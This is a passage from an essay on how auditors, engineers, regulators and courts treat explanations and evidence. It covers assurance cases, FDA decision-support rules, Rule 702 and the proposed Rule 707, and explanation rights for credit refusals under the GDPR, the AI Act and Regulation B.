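| Supporting claim | Argument (a fluent explanation could fill this column) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The load will not exceed 10 kN/m | This figure covers the floor's own weight and the load that the building code sets for offices | The code and the architect's drawings |
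| The bending stress will stay below 140 MPa | The ends can rotate, so the largest moment is *wL²*/8 = 45 kN·m and the stress is 136 MPa | A drawing of the end connections and a second engineer's calculation |
| 140 MPa is a safe stress for this steel | The design standard allows it for this grade | The clause and the manufacturer's certificate |
| The builders installed this beam | The size and markings on site match the design | An inspector's record |

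A further argument connects the four rows to the main claim. If all four are true, the beam is adequate, because bending determines whether a beam like this passes.

A language model could write the whole middle column and that final argument without looking at the building. It could just as easily write "the ends are fixed, so the largest moment is *wL²*/12", and only the drawing of the connections would show that this is wrong. This is why an assurance case requires evidence as well as argument.

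The case gives no evidence for its final argument, which may well be false. If the beam is 240 mm deep, it will sag by about 20 mm under the full load. A common limit for floors above plaster ceilings is 1/360 of the span, which here is about 17 mm. The beam is strong enough but could still crack the ceiling, and nothing in the case would prompt anyone to check for this.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases invite this kind of omission because confirmation bias leads people who have to argue that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is. Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had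 left many hazards unresolved. Leveson would rather have engineers start by looking for ways the system could be unsafe.

Defenders of assurance cases have responded by making reviewers write down specific doubts, such as "the beam may sag too far", which must then be resolved in the case. This helps only if somebody thinks of the doubt. According to Azarang, the computer scientist John Rushby separates doubts about the logic of a case, which a program can help check, from doubts that need human experience. Noticing that a limit on sagging is missing takes human experience. Lean, similarly, can't detect that a specification leaves out the discount.

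AI probably makes the bias worse, since anyone can ask a model to argue that a beam is adequate and get a complete middle column in seconds. But a reviewer can just as easily ask it to argue that the beam will fail, and might at least get a list of things to check.

### Whether the doctor can review the basis

American law gives explanations an unusually direct role in deciding which medical software counts as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information about a patient or similar material, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily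 on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Suppose a program suggests halving a drug dose because the patient's kidneys are weak, and shows the kidney test result and the guideline that recommends the lower dose. The doctor can check both and reach the same conclusion herself, so the program could meet the fourth condition. Another program combines hundreds of measurements and reports a 78% chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. This program would probably not meet the condition, because the doctor has no similar way to reach that figure herself.

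The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that software or its labelling identify the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

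The January revision also changed how the agency treats time pressure, which used to be a reason for software to fail the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that it now counts under the fourth, because a doctor who has to act at once may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. The fourth condition is a better place for it, since showing a guideline on the screen doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. But the agency still has not defined "time-critical". It will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. The agency also became more willing to exempt software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

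Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device and falls under the agency's ordinary regulation, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Makers of riskier devices must usually provide evidence of safety and performance before selling them. An opaque system can therefore reach hospitals if it has been through that process, much as London, and Durán and Jongsma, would wish, while software with a reviewable basis can avoid it.

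The exemption is generous because it depends on what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do. None of the four conditions requires the maker to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations by reading the basis for them, and in the trials with clinicians, explanations did not reliably help them do so. It is also unclear whether "basis" means what produced the recommendation or what supports it. If a language model attached a guideline after producing the recommendation, that could satisfy the doctor, but not a hospital that needs the software to follow the guideline's next edition.

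### Experts and machines in court

Most witnesses in an American court may report what they saw or heard but have little room to give opinions. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert give opinions if the party calling her shows that four things are more likely than not: her knowledge will help the judge or jury, she has sufficient facts or data, her principles and methods are reliable, and her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

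In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court made judges responsible for screening scientific expert testimony. It suggested they consider whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, the technique's error rate and the standards controlling its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Testimony need not meet every factor, but a fluent account of the conclusion meets none of them. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word.

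Rule 702 also covers experts who rely on AI, and lawyers have begun to ask what those experts typed. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom 3M hired as an expert after a fatal explosion in Houston. During pretrial questioning, he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to show "how 3M is 0% at fault". The prompts revealed, as the report could not, that he had asked for an argument for a conclusion he had already chosen. The opposing lawyer told the jury that AI had written 90% of the report he signed. The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M, but it is unknown how much the prompts influenced that decision. In a separate federal case, a magistrate judge ordered a party to disclose its expert's prompts because the expert had used AI to select documents, which made the prompts part of her method. That order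 was on hold in early December 2026 while a district judge reviewed it.

Rule 702 does not cover machine output presented without an expert witness. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The federal committee on evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four conditions to machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

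The proposed rule drew more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Furman (2026), says most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward but prepared a revised draft about "artificial intelligence". Under this draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance.

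Under the note attached to the draft, a judge should usually find that a party relying on a system nobody can explain has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by showing how the developers trained the system and by presenting, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. The judge would normally also consider whether those studies covered circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone could reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. Checking for similar circumstances is right for cases like the self-employed loan applicants, because an average can hide the errors for that group. The note is less convincing where it attributes inexplicable results to machines that have learned to program themselves, because a neural network can be just as hard to explain when its weights never change.

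Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was at least three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who advised the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as close to shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

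Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The committee thinks this rule probably does not apply to AI, because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Ontario is considering a third approach, disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposals that would make parties disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and the prompts. The proposals were awaiting the attorney general's approval in November.

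### Where the professions differ

Before auditors, engineers, clinicians and courts accept even a persuasive account on an important question, they want evidence that could have contradicted it, such as a customer's letter, a second calculation, a patient's kidney test or an error rate. They also want a particular person to be responsible for relying on the account.

Courts, engineers and auditors require different degrees of certainty. A judge can admit an expert's opinion if it is more likely than not to be reliable, partly because the other side can challenge it and the jury can reject it. An engineer who was only 51% sure that a beam would hold could not responsibly sign the design. An auditor has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to what the PCAOB calls an appropriately low level, so she collects more evidence where the risk is greater.

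They also differ over whether it matters how a result was produced. An auditor testing a control needs to know that staff carried it out, even if this month's figures happen to be right, because she is also concerned with whether next month's will be. Judges look at an expert's method for a similar reason. But an engineer who has recalculated the stress in one beam can mostly ignore how the assistant got its figure.

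The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started from the explanation itself. The four principles that Phillips and colleagues set out in 2021 are these:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people who are meant to use the explanation can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
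- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A chatbot that replies to "explain this" in clear English meets the first principle and usually the second. The third is faithfulness, and the tests with planted hints show that readers cannot assume it. To meet the fourth, the beam assistant would have to decline a type of structure that its makers had never tested. None of the principles requires the answer to be right, although the fourth makes wrong answers less likely.

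The closest thing to a successor is the institute's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It lists explainability as one of several characteristics of a trustworthy system and treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others. That order is closer to how auditors, engineers, clinicians and courts work.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

All four professions also rely on people who cannot fully explain their own judgment. An experienced engineer may sense that a beam is too small before she calculates anything. Phillips and colleagues also applied their principles to people, and concluded from psychological research that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. Demanding more of a machine may therefore seem unfair, as Zerilli argues.

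Engineers, auditors and courts require more from an expert than an unsupported judgment. An engineer can act on a hunch by doing the calculation, but she cannot put the hunch in the design file. If a company hires a specialist to value a building, the PCAOB requires the company's auditor to assess the specialist's skill and how far the company could influence the result, and to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods. The auditor does not have to find out what the specialist was thinking. A court expects a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience led to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the conclusion, and how she applied it to the facts.

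In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an experienced analyst's opinion on why a tyre had burst in an accident that killed a passenger. The analyst blamed a defect because he had not found at least two of four signs of misuse. The tyre showed all four to a limited degree, but he judged them too slight to count. The Court accepted that experience can be a good basis for expert evidence, but it found no sign that other experts in the field used his test or made such fine distinctions.

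Courts have not always been so strict, so the objection has some merit. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it, and so did an expert appointed by the court. They could all explain the match by pointing to similarities between the prints, but their confirmations were not independent. Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

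Mayfield's case supports testing experts more than it supports exempting machines from explanation. In 2011 researchers gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints with known answers and counted their mistakes, without asking how they had reached their decisions. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of the comparisons of prints from the same person. The draft note to Rule 707 would let a party offer the same kind of evidence for an AI system that nobody can explain. But even an error rate of 0.1% would not have cleared Mayfield, because computers had picked his print out of millions as one of the closest matches, and similar prints from different people are the most likely to fool an examiner.

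## What the law requires for people subject to automated decisions

When a computer refuses someone a loan or phone contract, she has nothing to show an expert until the company tells her what it used to make the decision. In Mayfield's case, an expert could at least compare his fingerprint with the one from Madrid. European and American law both require companies to tell her something, but they differ on how much, and on what she can do with it.

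### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically scored her as not creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Articles 13 and 14 require companies that make significant decisions solely by automated means to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 15 lets people request the same information.

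Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that it did, and Wachter and colleagues argued that it did not. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding on its own.

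Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019. The company told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so. When she went to court again, the judges saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, while the profiling behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

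An expert consulted by the Vienna court said CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

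The Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the expert's list. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which data it used and how they led to the result.

A company cannot satisfy the Court with a complex formula, which few people could understand, or with an account of every computing step, which is neither concise nor intelligible. A neural network's weights would therefore not be enough, even though they determine the output exactly. But a complex system does not excuse a company from giving an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual statements that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

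The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must faithfully describe the calculation used to make the decision, so a plausible account of a different calculation is not enough. If the score in CK's letter differed from the one behind the refusal, she is entitled to see the real profile and to have the company explain how it was produced.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

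CK can check her own data under a separate part of Article 15, but the ruling gives her no direct way to test whether the explanation is true. Regulators can demand the information needed to test it, but someone has to suspect a problem first. CK had an unusually good reason for suspicion because the company's own documents contradicted each other.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as one if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. The system must be intended for a use on the act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health,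 safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

It is unclear when this right starts. The act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed some duties and the rules for some kinds of system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter of the act from those obligations, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that the right does not apply until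 the rules on those systems do. Complying now is the safer course for a bank, but applicants may be unable to rely on the right before December 2027.

Article 86 may not apply to consumer loans, because it covers only cases where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that the revised Consumer Credit Directive provides that right. Under the directive, a borrower can demand a clear explanation whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the decision. The borrower can also ask for human intervention and a review. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). A rejected job applicant could still use Article 86, because no similar directive covers that case.

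### The American duty to give reasons

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, states in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

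The circular also covers decisions based on unusual data. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague a reason. The lender would have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods she bought.

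The agency has since withdrawn one of its circulars, in May 2025, according to an entry in the National Consumer Law Center's library, NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). That circular stated that lenders are not excused from giving reasons for a refusal when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The entry for the later circular, NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), has no note of withdrawal, so that circular appears to remain in place. The withdrawal did not create an exception for complex models, because the duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, which still bind lenders.

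### Two letters about one loan

Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example asks to borrow 20,000 from a bank in Vienna and another in Ohio. Both use the same rule as before, so her income after debt payments must be at least one and a half times the loan. The following letter would probably fail in both places:

> "We assessed your application automatically, giving equal weight to several personal and financial factors. Unfortunately, it did not meet our lending criteria."

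The bank's explanation would not satisfy the GDPR because the applicant cannot tell from it which data the bank used or how. It would also fall short of Article 86 of the EU AI Act because it discloses that a system was involved but omits the main elements of the decision. Regulation B expressly rejects reasons that refer only to a lender's internal standards or to a failure to reach a qualifying score.

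A better letter would be:

> "We refused your request for 20,000 because your income after debt payments is too low for a loan of that size. Our system made this decision without staff involvement. It used the income of 30,000 from your application and the yearly debt payments of 6,000 from the credit register. That leaves 24,000, and this loan requires 30,000. The system would have approved a loan of 16,000. If a figure is wrong or we have overlooked something, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision."

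This would probably pass if it is true. It identifies the data, the principle and the system's role, and she can follow it with no mathematics beyond subtraction. The Ohio bank could write much less. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income" are both reasons on the regulator's sample form, and the official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Regulation B also does not entitle her to a review by a person. If the debt figure came from a credit report, she can dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

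### Accurate reasons that are no help

A bank can give specific, accurate reasons that the applicant has no way to challenge. If the Ohio bank's model lowers the scores of people who buy from discount furniture shops, the bank could comply by telling her so. She did buy a sofa from one, so to object she would need to know whether such customers default more often and whether she is an exception. In Vienna she would have a better argument, because the Consumer Credit Directive limits what the bank may consider to necessary and proportionate information about a borrower's finances.

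A true explanation can also hide a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If the bank tells her which ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers already qualifies. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have secured the mortgage, that may be equally true, but she will probably start saving and miss the error. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could catch such errors more easily by showing applicants the data it holds and asking them to confirm it. A better refusal letter would list the figures and where they came from.

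Several counterfactual explanations of a decision can be true at once, so a company can choose to give the one least likely to cause it trouble. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. An employer that mentions only the experience has told the truth but concealed his best ground for complaint. Checking for every such ground means testing characteristics in combination as well as separately, because a model might reject someone who would have succeeded only as both white and male. With ten characteristics that an employer must not use, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

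### Reasons the model did not use

Real credit models often have far more than three inputs, and banks may use the attribution methods described earlier to find the main reasons. These methods can be wrong about the model. Suppose a bank's model considers how long an applicant has been a customer but not how long she has been in her job. The bank explains the model with a simpler one that uses time in the job, because the two are usually correlated. It then writes to her that her employment history is too short.

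This letter is specific and plausible but false, so it violates both Regulation B and the GDPR as the Court reads it. She is unlikely to find out, because if she stays in her job for two years and applies again, she will also have been a customer for two years longer, and the approval will seem to confirm the explanation. Only someone who can change one input at a time, or who knows what the inputs are, would notice that the explanation is false.

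Applicants may also read too much into a correct explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who tries to follow a counterfactual explanation from her bank. She assumes that it will still hold if other facts about her change, which the method does not guarantee. For example, she might raise her income by changing jobs, and the model might then penalise her for being new to the job.

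### Whether the right is hollow

Górski calls the current practice a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with a duty of transparency but consumers gain nothing of substance. In his view, explanation methods serve developers who want to improve a model. He mentions studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of these methods. Average weights are especially unhelpful, because income might count for half of the score on average even though credit history decided a particular case. Before the 2025 judgment, an appeal court in Amsterdam and a federal court in Austria had required companies to disclose only such averages.

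He would instead have companies justify a decision by stating the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. He notes that a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided, and says a bank that relies on a score should likewise have to defend its refusal.

He is right that a refused borrower needs an argument she can answer. The Court has already excluded bare formulas, which deals with part of his complaint. But a justification alone would repeat the problem with CK's letter, so the bank's defence has to start from what its system actually did. This matters even more if language models eventually write the justifications. Górski suggests they could, with support from logical rules because the models can invent facts.

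*An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights "reassuring but ultimately misleading", arguing that legal and machine reasoning are too different for one to be expressed in terms of the other. This may be true of a model with thousands of interacting inputs, but it is not true of every automated decision, as the three-figure loan shows. A bank can also choose a model it can explain.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods reveal at most an error in some similar case. They conclude that a company that offers only such explanations has not made an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Court's suggestion that a counterfactual statement might be enough.

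Defenders of the right to an explanation can reply that its purpose doesn't require full causal knowledge. The Court described the main purpose as enabling people to express their point of view and contest the decision, and the CFPB's circular mentions correcting mistakes and detecting discrimination. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual statement may be too weak to overturn a refusal but strong enough to prompt a review. They also object that replacing individual explanations with general audits, as Taylor and others propose, would leave the affected person unable to do anything herself.

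This reply is convincing when the review can uncover what the explanation could not. If the applicant paid off a loan in March and the register still lists it, the better letter gives her all she needs without requiring her to understand the model. The reply is less convincing when the applicant doesn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote would let people submit a limited number of changed inputs they choose themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the system. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy. They concede that their proposal would cost money and might help people game the system.

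The hardest case is an applicant whose figures are all correct but who belongs to a group for which the model makes poor predictions, such as the self-employed. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles her to try changed inputs, submit further evidence and learn whether equally good models would give her a different result. Her right to express her point of view supports submitting further evidence, but the 2025 judgment does not require a bank to train extra models. Without results from other models, she depends on the person who reviews her file. If the reviewer may only correct the figures and rerun the same model, she will be refused again.
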